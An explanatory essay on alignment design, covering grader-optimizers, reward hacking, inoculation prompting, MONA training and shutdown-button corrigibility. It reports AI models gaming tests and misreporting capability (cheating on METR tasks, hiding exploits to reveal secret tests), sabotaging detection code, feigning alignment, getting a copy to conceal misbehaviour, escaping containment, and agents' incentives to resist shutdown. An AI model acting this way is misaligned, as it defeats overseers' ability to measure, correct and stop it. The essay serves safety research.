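The boy who asks a friend for brain surgery is an example from a correspondent who posts as tailcalled. It is a simpler case because it involves no hostile person and hardly any search. The boy comes to believe that he gets distracted partly because he has never had surgery, so he tries to remove that cause, as he did with the Fortnite conversation.

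Reflection may not save him, because he has to predict whether the operation will lead to more hard work using the same mistaken model of the brain that suggested the operation. Asking a more general question, such as how often amateur surgery goes well, would help. Turner also conceded that if someone who wanted the boy to be lazy controlled everything he saw, the boy would probably think of ideas that fooled him.

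Turner points out that the boy makes such errors only by accident. This is reassuring when an agent makes many small decisions and can learn from its mistakes, but less so when a single mistake is fatal, as it was for the boy. A designer who uses reflective planning for irreversible actions needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's world model.

### Becoming more intelligent

Turner also considered an objection from an imagined version of Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI. An AI that becomes more intelligent will in effect consider more options, and this could bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answered that an AI that wants diamonds would not want to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. If it could foresee this result, it would improve itself in some other way. The imagined Soares replied that the AI would then have to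 solve the alignment problem for its successors. Turner agreed, but thought the AI would have advantages that human designers lack.

Shah is less confident that an agent with good values can safely be left to improve itself. He compares this to giving people the power to edit their own brains, and expects several would carelessly destroy themselves. He thinks an agent that succeeded would do so by reflecting on its values and checking for harmful side effects before each change. An evaluator could make the same checks on a grader-optimizer, so Shah doesn't count them as an advantage of Turner's design.

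Turner's main evidence that reflective planning works is that people do it, at least sometimes. He offers a sketch of it but admits that he has no satisfactory pseudocode. Neither he nor his critics tested their claims on a working system.

Parts of it are testable, however. A designer could build two versions of a planner, only one of which predicts where a line of thought will lead before pursuing it, and let both examine the same number of plans. A second judge, hidden from both planners, could count how many of the plans each version keeps are badly overrated. The designer could also offer the planner a tool that finds the plan its own evaluator would score highest, and see whether the planner declines to use it. The designer would still have to find out why the planner declined, since it may have learned only to refuse that sort of offer when someone is watching.

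## Training the goal without training pursuit of the score

An agent that wants diamonds will protect that goal, but it would protect a wrong goal just as carefully, so developers have to get the goal right in training. Turner's remedy stops the finished agent from aiming at an evaluator's output, but developers usually train with scores, so they still need an evaluator to train the agent.

### Instilling the wrong goal

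In Shah's example, trainers mistakenly reward an AI for photographs of diamonds. If the AI came to value photographs, it would pursue them as hard as a grader-optimizer pursues its score, so the designers would be no better off.

Trainers have made mistakes of this kind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand whose trainers wanted it to grasp an object. People judged its attempts through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The hand needn't have had any notion of deceiving anyone, since training made hovering more common simply because people approved of it.

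Byrnes objects that the conflict with the programmer has only moved outside the AI's own planning. This objection also concerns a goal that differs from the intended one. Shah thinks every attempt to get one agent to act for another has this problem.

Turner and Charles Foster, who sided with him, replied that how an agent thinks and how developers train it are separate questions. Developers would have to train a grader-optimizer too, and they might get one that pursued the wrong evaluator. On this view, both designs are hard to train, but only the grader-optimizer also needs an evaluator that it can't exploit.

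Shah doubts that the two problems are separate. To instil the right goal, trainers have to tell good plans from bad ones, or they will reward the wrong thoughts. But trainers who can do that already have an evaluator that is hard to fool, which is the extra thing a grader-optimizer needs. He calls this argument loose and says its main weakness is that evaluations 80% of the way to perfect might be enough to instil a goal, while a grader-optimizer might need more than 99%.

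That weakness matters a lot because the two evaluators receive different inputs. An evaluator used in training has to be right about the episodes that actually occur, perhaps a few million of them. Turner made this point to a reader who thought the diamond AI's reward function would have to be robust. The reader was worried about mundane cases: someone accidentally shows the AI a piece of cubic zirconia, the scoring software freezes for a few minutes, or the AI puts a diamond where the sensors can't detect it. The reader wasn't worried about hypnotic patterns of flashing lights, which ordinary training wouldn't produce.

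However, training is itself a kind of search, and it can make a rare mistake common. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a trick that the evaluator overrates by 1.1. A trick that first appears in one episode in 10,000 will appear in half of them after about 97 rounds. This is why the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments failed under reinforcement learning, even though they never had to score every possible text. Trainers don't need a perfect evaluator, but they need to catch a trick while it is still rare.

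Foster would rather judge the AI's reasons than its plans. If developers could read a network's thoughts during training, they could see which ones each reward strengthened, even if the plans were too complicated to assess. Shah agreed that this would help, and said he would count it as a way of evaluating plans. Foster still found values-executors more promising, though not obviously so, and Shah remained unsure.

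Shah and Turner differ less about what developers should do next. Shah expects that most AI systems in the near future will have direct goals, even if developers train them with methods such as debate. He would still work on better oversight, because trainers need it to notice when an agent has acquired a slightly wrong goal. Turner thinks that researchers who keep picturing grader-optimizers will waste years trying to build evaluators that nothing can exploit.

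### Whether reward becomes the aim

Even a reward that trainers give correctly could have a bad effect if it taught the agent to want rewards. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward doesn't, in general, teach agents this. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

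Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. In policy-gradient training, a common kind of reinforcement learning, each press strengthens the tendencies that led to it, presumably those to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it could work out that pressing it would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy. A robot that cares about tidying would then have a reason to leave the button alone.

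Turner disputes the usual objection that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects them for high reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, Turner argues, but people do not optimize for that. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks the goal.

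This answer also supports Shah's argument. If developers can't tell from a perfect training record whether an agent wants reward or diamonds, they can't tell whether it wants diamonds or transparent rocks either. They need a test in which agents with these different goals would behave differently, like moving the coin in CoinRun.

Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests. In 2023 he added a note that it concerns policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of their environment. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Another participant pointed out that an agent that plans by optimizing an explicit reward function clearly does aim at reward. Turner's claim therefore does not cover a planner that consults a reward model before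 it acts.

Turner has also given up his 2022 argument that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training and so has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models learn about reward from human writing before their reinforcement learning begins. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and behave accordingly. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

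Turner distinguishes reward optimization from *specification gaming*, which means satisfying a task's literal requirements in an unintended way, for example by writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. People call both reward hacking, but Turner says that researchers have seen plenty of specification gaming and almost no reward optimization. In an experiment called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic gradually trained a model towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

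The distinction is hard to make in practice. A model that reliably hard-codes test answers fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it gets reward without completing the task. To judge his forecast, he also requires that the system try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. A system that only searched for text its reward model overrated might not meet that condition, but it would still be a grader-optimizer. His forecast could therefore come true while designers still faced the problem he warned them about.

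### What models learn from flawed tests

The most detailed evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained language model several ways to cheat on programming tests, either by training it on documents that described the tricks or by describing them in its prompt. One trick makes a program exit with a success code before any test has run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks.

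The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be better aligned than it was. It also cooperated with people who had harmful aims. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

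Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general. Pursuing high scores could explain why the model sabotaged the detector, since a working detector would make cheating harder. It doesn't explain why the model would help a stranger with a harmful project, which brought no reward. The model seems to have learned something more like a bad character than a tendency to seek reward.

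This result supports part of each side's argument. As Turner had said, reward did not simply become the model's aim. But as Shah had feared, mistaken rewards instilled values that nobody wanted, and these values were much further from the intended goal than photographs are from diamonds. The researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so the rates they measured don't show how often this happens by accident.

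Developers do end up with models that cheat. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

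METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
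|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The largest is about 24 times the smallest, so anyone who counted every passed test as a success would badly overestimate what the model can do without cheating.

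Finding a secret test suite takes some understanding of how the evaluation works, but it doesn't show that the model wants high scores for their own sake. METR was mainly measuring capability, and it warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If a model wrote that it should do something "to get higher reward", that wouldn't settle the matter either. Turner notes that the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AIs, seeking reward as a means to something else, or really valuing reward. In August METR reported that agents that misbehaved in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand the scorer. That is closer to an interest in the evaluator, but it leaves open why the agents had that interest.

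A designer could test whether a model pursues high scores by giving it many different tasks in which it can either do the job but fail the test, or pass the test without doing the job. A habit learned from programming tests should weaken as the tasks become less like programming, whereas pursuit of high scores should appear wherever the model infers that something is scoring it.

A model's motive helps predict what it will do next, but a design can break the non-adversarial principle whatever that motive is. If training has taught a model to look for hidden tests, its developers are running a computation that searches for ways around their evaluation.

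Training away visible cheating also carries a risk. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since it might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

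### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can sometimes keep a flawed reward and change what the model learns from it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Suppose a set of training examples contains programs that pass the one visible test and fail on everything else. The developer adds an instruction to write such programs and trains the model on the examples. The model can then learn to write them when asked instead of always, and the developer removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

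A simple model shows why this might work. Suppose the network writes either an honest program or a cheating one, and cheats with probability p. Training on one cheating example raises the log-odds of cheating in proportion to 1 − p. If the network cheats 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt, this factor is 0.98. If the added request already makes it cheat 90% of the time, the factor is only 0.10. Training then changes the network less because it was already likely to cheat.

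The simple model predicts that requests which produce more of the bad behaviour before training will protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The exception was the Qwen 2 base model. It didn't cheat under any of the requests before training, but the requests still protected it, so a smaller push can't be the whole explanation.

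The experiments covered four kinds of bad behaviour: cheating on programming tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, and writing abusive replies. Inoculation reduced all four with little loss of the skills the training was meant to teach. Even though every training example for Qwen 2 was a cheat, two of the four inoculation requests produced a model that wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, worked much worse.

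The method can be fragile. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against flattery far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In early experiments protection seemed to weaken as training went on, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request. Developers also have to know which bad behaviour to ask for, so the method can't protect against behaviour nobody has noticed.

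Wichers and colleagues trained only on fixed examples, but MacDiarmid and colleagues tried inoculation in reinforcement learning by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on other tests was 75% to 90% lower than without the instruction. Both versions had the same tests, tricks and rewards, and differed only in whether cheating meant disobeying. This is strong evidence for Turner's view that a reward doesn't by itself determine what an agent comes to value.

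Changing the model's beliefs in advance apparently does not replace the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on synthetic documents did not inoculate them against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

Results on reward hacking itself are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models had to combine numbers into an arithmetic expression, and could cheat by altering the file that checked it. Both cheated almost every time with an added hint in the training prompt, and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reported much less success. Its inoculated model still cheated in roughly 23% to 45% of cases and lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning normally adds. Under some prompts it was less accurate than the untrained model. A stronger KL penalty also reduced cheating in those experiments, but mainly by stopping the model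 from learning much.

Inoculation in reinforcement learning gives a model permission to cheat, so the model will probably practise honest solutions less. *Recontextualization*, which Azarbal, Turner and colleagues proposed in October 2025, avoids this by using one prompt when the model writes answers and a different prompt when it is trained on them.

| Method | Prompt when the model writes an answer | Prompt when training updates the model |
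|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Neutral | Neutral |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Allows or requests cheating | The same |
| Recontextualization | Discourages cheating | Allows cheating |

The first prompt discourages cheating, so the model produces fewer cheats for a flawed reward to strengthen. Training then pairs its mostly honest answers with a prompt that allows cheating, so the model learns to be honest even when cheating is allowed. Azarbal and colleagues report that this reduced several kinds of specification gaming, including writing programs to satisfy incorrect tests, without improving the reward function.

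*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach, labelling each training example with the kind of evaluation behind it so that the model can learn how behaviour should change as evaluation gets stricter. So far, only two deliberately small experiments support the approach.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

A model that has learned to misbehave only when asked may also misbehave under prompts that don't ask it to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure programs with a prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when the prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". That description did not have this effect on the original model.

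Another experiment trained models to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question had a certain format. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31% of their answers to that format. The researchers inoculated ten models by telling them during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of the ten then claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers when they had no system prompt. With the training instruction restored, the rate rose to almost 100%, excluding one model in which inoculation had failed. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the behaviour back at substantial rates.

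Reinforcement learning differs from these experiments because the model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself. Given the exact inoculation prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave none when the prompt only resembled the inoculation prompt. Learning from its own answers didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B. Recontextualization may be at a disadvantage here, because it trains the model on answers the model wrote under a different prompt.

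Diluting the bad examples can hide the problem in the same way. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the model was told to answer in the format of a Python program.

Turner describes values as influences that are active only in certain situations, and these models fit that description well. The abusive husband in his example could avoid the one house where he became dangerous, but a deployed model doesn't choose its prompts. Good behavior on ordinary questions is also little evidence of how the model will behave on prompts that resemble the training ones. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test the finished model on such prompts, including ones with the opposite meaning.

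### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

All these methods still reward the model for results. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The overseer rates each action before seeing its results. Such an agent has no separate long-term goal to protect, so it will resist correction only if the overseer would approve of that. It still aims for a high rating, which makes it a grader-optimizer over single actions. Turner's exception for such agents applies only while the actions are simple.

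Farquhar and colleagues (2025), a group at Google DeepMind that includes Shah, turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for everything that follows it. If r is the reward at each step, then step t of an episode with T steps gets

r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T).

MONA instead gives it

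r(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer looks far ahead, but training never passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

Suppose the diamond AI first chooses an instrument for testing its stones and then makes them. The numbers are invented.

| Instrument | Later reward | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Crude, and accepts the clear crystal | 1.0 | 0.2 |
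| Accurate | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the crude instrument because it leads to a higher reward for fake diamonds, while MONA favours the accurate one. The overseer only has to know that an accurate instrument is better than a crude one, and doesn't have to know about the crystal.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In a loan-review task, ordinary training taught the model to pass hidden information from one step to the next. In a simple grid world, an agent trained the ordinary way learned to block a camera with a box to collect more reward than it had earned. MONA prevented these behaviors without detecting them and without using information that ordinary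 training lacked.

MONA works only against tricks that take several steps. If a single answer can fool the overseer, MONA will reinforce it, as any other method would. The overseer must also give approval before seeing the results, since approval based on how earlier steps turned out would restore the incentive that MONA removes.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't easily learn a good first step that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Krakovna and colleagues mention move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal, but an expert who had to approve each move in training might well have rejected it. In Go the rules determine the winner, so rewarding outcomes is fairly safe, and step-by-step approval would weaken the program while adding little protection. The case for MONA is stronger when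 an agent can corrupt the measurement of its own results and people can still recognise a sensible next step.

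## Adding safeguards the agent has no reason to fight

No training method yet guarantees that an agent will end up with the intended goal, so its designers will want ways to stop it. Yudkowsky's version of the principle covers how they choose these safeguards and how far they rely on them. For an off-switch, Arbital advises designers to ask first how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it.

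### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an AI from doing harm if, for example, it unexpectedly gets access to the Internet during development.

- A *directed* AI uses the Internet well, because it wants good results and understands which actions lead to them.
- A *limited* AI does nothing with the Internet, because its programmers haven't yet approved it as something to think about or act on.
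- *Opposing* the AI means physically isolating its computers, so that it can't reach the Internet even if it wants to.

Directing and limiting both satisfy the non-adversarial principle. A directed AI runs only searches that its designers would be glad to see succeed, and a limited AI doesn't run the harmful search. Designers who oppose an AI assume that it is already running a harmful search and try to make that search fail. The remedies for a planner that fools its evaluator fall into roughly the same three groups. Training the planner to want diamonds directs it, letting it consider only the settings of an approved press limits it, and strengthening the evaluator against its attacks opposes it.

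Whether an agent has a reason to fight a safeguard depends on what the agent wants. An AI that wants real diamonds has a reason to protect the laboratory that tests its stones, because fakes waste its graphite. But if a grader-optimizer loses points whenever the laboratory exposes a fake, it has a reason to interfere with the tests. An off-switch is harder to make acceptable to an agent, since even the AI that wants real diamonds will make fewer of them once it is off.

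Yudkowsky allows designers to use measures that oppose the AI. Arbital compares these to the concrete containment building of a nuclear power station. Engineers build it in case the core melts down, but they don't plan to let the core melt down and rely on the concrete. Similarly, designers should keep an unfinished AI off the Internet even if they believe it is safe, but its safety shouldn't depend on the isolation. If the AI tries to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed. If they only block the escape route and keep running the same AI, they have begun to rely on containment.

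### The omnipotence test

Designers can test whether a design relies on containment by imagining that the containment is useless. Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. If it would do harm, only ignorance or weakness is holding it back, and he would treat that as a bug.

An AI that wants as many diamonds as possible fails the test, because with unlimited power it would turn everything into diamond. An AI passes if it makes diamonds only with presses its engineers have approved and stops to ask whenever a new method becomes available. It is enough for an AI to notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself, and it doesn't have to use unlimited power well.

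Yudkowsky defends the test against the objection that it is too strict because no real AI will be omnipotent. He compares the AI to rocket software. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash the program and blow up the engines, its engineers would conclude that the program had a serious fault, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. He also distrusts designers' guesses about what an AI can't do. For example, programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and then press a pause button are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. He would have the AI itself detect the gain and pause until the programmers approved use of the added ability.

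The test works best on a design with a written goal, because designers can reason about what that goal would lead to. With a trained neural network, they first have to know what goal it has learned, and they can only observe how it behaves with the power it currently has. The test is therefore better at revealing a bad design than at showing that a trained model is safe.

### What an AI would have to want about its off-switch

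Researchers have studied the shutdown button more than any other safeguard of this kind. A simple program stops when someone presses the button, but shutdown becomes difficult when an agent built to make diamonds understands that it can't make any while it is off. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that adding a shutdown routine to the agent's code isn't enough. The rest of the code still searches for ways to make diamonds, so an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to delete the routine.

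According to Arbital, designers who want to direct the agent must ensure that it:

- wants the button to exist;
- wants to suspend itself after someone presses it;
- wants the button to reflect what the operators decide;
- doesn't want to influence that decision in either direction;
- doesn't want anything other than an orderly suspension to follow.

Designers might try to add these wishes one at a time, but each addition moves the problem somewhere else.

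| What designers add to the AI's goal | What the AI now has a reason to do |
|---|---|
| The button should exist | Keep the button but prevent anyone from pressing it |
| The operators should be able to press it if they want to | Make sure that they don't want to |
| The AI should shut down after a press | Build a helper that will go on making diamonds |

None of these additions removes the AI's goal of making diamonds, and almost any plan for doing so goes better if something keeps running to carry it out. Preventing the AI from ever thinking about the button would avoid the conflict in principle, but an AI that is good at explaining its observations will probably discover the button, because the best explanation of its surroundings includes one.

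In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) reject deception penalties for a similar reason. An agent whose goal differs from the programmers' still gains by misleading them, so a penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of doing so that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

An agent is *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, including by turning it off. Soares and colleagues study corrigibility in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal utility if they don't press the button and a separate shutdown utility if they do.

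Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down is worth c, and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50%. The agent can sacrifice 1 unit of normal utility to reduce that probability to 10%, or to raise it to 90%. Its expected utilities are

leave the programmers alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

discourage a press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

provoke a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c.

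The agent discourages a press if c is below 7.75 and provokes one if c is above 10.25. It leaves the programmers alone only between those values. If influencing them lowers its utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. A persuasive agent would lose little utility by influencing them, so its designers would have to set c almost exactly equal to the value of staying on. That value also changes. An agent that unexpectedly wins a lottery can achieve much more by staying on, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

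Setting c too high may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm to make the programmers press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) nevertheless proposes AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this would avoid some dangerous incentives and act as a trip wire for dangerous abilities, and that designers can overcome the problem of manipulation.

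Thornley (2024) recommends that philosophers and decision theorists work on the shutdown problem, although he considers it more an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives or the person. He proposes making the AI indifferent, so that it has nothing to gain by interfering.

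Soares and colleagues do this by adding a correction to the shutdown utility. For each first action a, the correction is

f(a) = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if someone does).

After a press, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction, f(a). On average, this total equals the utility it would have expected without a press, so the agent won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because its earlier action has already fixed f(a) and its later actions affect only the shutdown utility.

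This solves the problem in the previous example, but it creates two others. First, the agent has no reason to make its helpers obey the button. Suppose the diamond AI is writing software for a fleet of presses, and adding a shutdown routine would mean making one fewer diamond.

| | With the routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
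| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the routine. The presses would then keep running after a shutdown, but the correction compensates the agent for this failure, however bad it is. Soares and colleagues think this flaw in the method will be hard to fix because compensation is central to it.

The other fault is that the agent chooses as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. A more powerful agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever one failed. It would also have an incentive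 to stop programmers from pressing the button after what it regards as good news.

Another approach gives fixed weights to the cases where the button is pressed and where it isn't, whatever their real probabilities. Arbital describes an agent that gives 75% of the weight to futures in which nobody presses the button. This agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

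Laurent Orseau and Armstrong found that an agent using Q-learning, an ordinary learning algorithm, doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. It values each situation by the best next step available, so an interruption doesn't lower the value it gives that situation. An agent using SARSA, another such algorithm, learns from the steps it actually took and can learn to avoid interruptions, though a small change to the algorithm corrects this. Both results assume an agent that can't reason about itself or alter its own code, so they don't cover the agents that cause most concern.

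Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, considers agents that can reason about preserving their goals. He adds a safety layer to such an agent and proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes", where the agent has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. He leaves open how the agent can fail safely after an outside attack succeeds.

### Ranking obedience above the task

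Instead of balancing shutdown against the task, a designer can put obedience first. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores, in this order of importance:

1. *Deference*: it waits for a person's approval instead of acting alone or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: it doesn't change the chance that the off-switch will work.
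3. *Truthfulness*: everything it tells the person is true.
4. *Caution*: it leaves a range of other goals as achievable as they were before.
5. *Usefulness*: it does its task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible act lowers the caution score by at least 0.1. Weights of 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which reduces the weighted sum by 68 points. The agent could gain at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 points on truthfulness, caution and the task together, so it waits for approval.

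Nayebi proves that in a game with a single decision, the best policy always waits, leaves the off switch alone and tells the truth. The designer needs only a limit on the value of the task, which is much easier to supply than the exact value of staying on.

Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result, so Nayebi adds two assumptions to show that people benefit. Shutting down must do no harm on average, and the person must refuse any action that, given what they know, is worth less than stopping. The second assumption is demanding because a plan that reaches the person has usually been selected by a search, so they have to allow for the optimizer's curse. An engineer who approves the clear crystal because its score looks excellent hasn't done this, and the agent's waiting for approval won't have prevented a bad decision.

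The scores may also be wrong. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error in the learned total and in the planning. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.001 allows up to about a 1.1% chance of a violation, even though the total can vary by more than 100 points. The abstract describes the error as a mean square, but the theorems as stated limit the largest error over all possible histories. The guarantee therefore requires an evaluator that is hard to fool on every history, which Turner doubts anyone can build. Nayebi accepts that the risk of reward hacking now depends on the quality of the evaluation.

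A heavy weight also can't repair a gap in a definition, which was Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties for deception.

Nayebi extends the result to many decisions, assuming that any helper the agent creates inherits the same five scores. The extension is narrower than it first appears. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted score limits. The margin for caution is at most the caution weight, while the sum is always more than 4.5 times that weight. Both conditions can hold only if

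9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ < 1/10.

The agent must therefore value a reward at the next step less than a tenth as much as the same reward now. The upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with each additional step. It soon exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives little assurance about an agent that plans a long project.

Checking an agent is even harder if an attacker can rewrite it. Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Someone could build an agent that breaks a rule exactly when another program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether any given program will finish. This result doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents, and Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

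### When nobody can verify what a model wants

The strongest practical objection to Yudkowsky's order of preference is that developers can't yet verify a trained model's goals. A model that cheats on tests may be pursuing any of several goals, and one that behaves well may have hidden ones. If developers can be wrong about the first line of defence, the other defences have to work even when the model is hostile.

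OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containment while it trains and studies new models. It expects alignment to matter more as a model gains wider access. Containment failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone for highly capable systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that existing evaluations also missed failures that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed.

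Developers who combine several imperfect defences need a way to judge whether those defences are enough. One way is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. In September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. It said it was working towards full safety cases, but acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called alignment training, including efforts not to reward cheating, the first line of defence. Yudkowsky puts the defences in the same order.

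The objection therefore doesn't refute the principle, because Yudkowsky also wants fallbacks in case the first line of defence fails. It does show that developers can't treat the fallbacks as an afterthought. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is hostile, and a 20% chance that a hostile model would defeat its containment. The risk of a breakout is 1%, and halving either figure halves it. But as models become more capable, the 20% may rise towards 100%, and the risk then rises towards 5% however much work developers have put into containment. At that stage, only lowering the chance of hostility would reduce the risk. A safety case that depends on containment also has to be specific to the model, since a more capable successor may defeat the same barriers.

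Developers of neural networks can't follow Yudkowsky's rule exactly, because they have to run a model before they can learn what goals it has. They need the containment during training. They can still apply the rule when they decide whether to give the model more access. If the containment has stopped an escape attempt, that is a reason to withhold further access until they understand the attempt.

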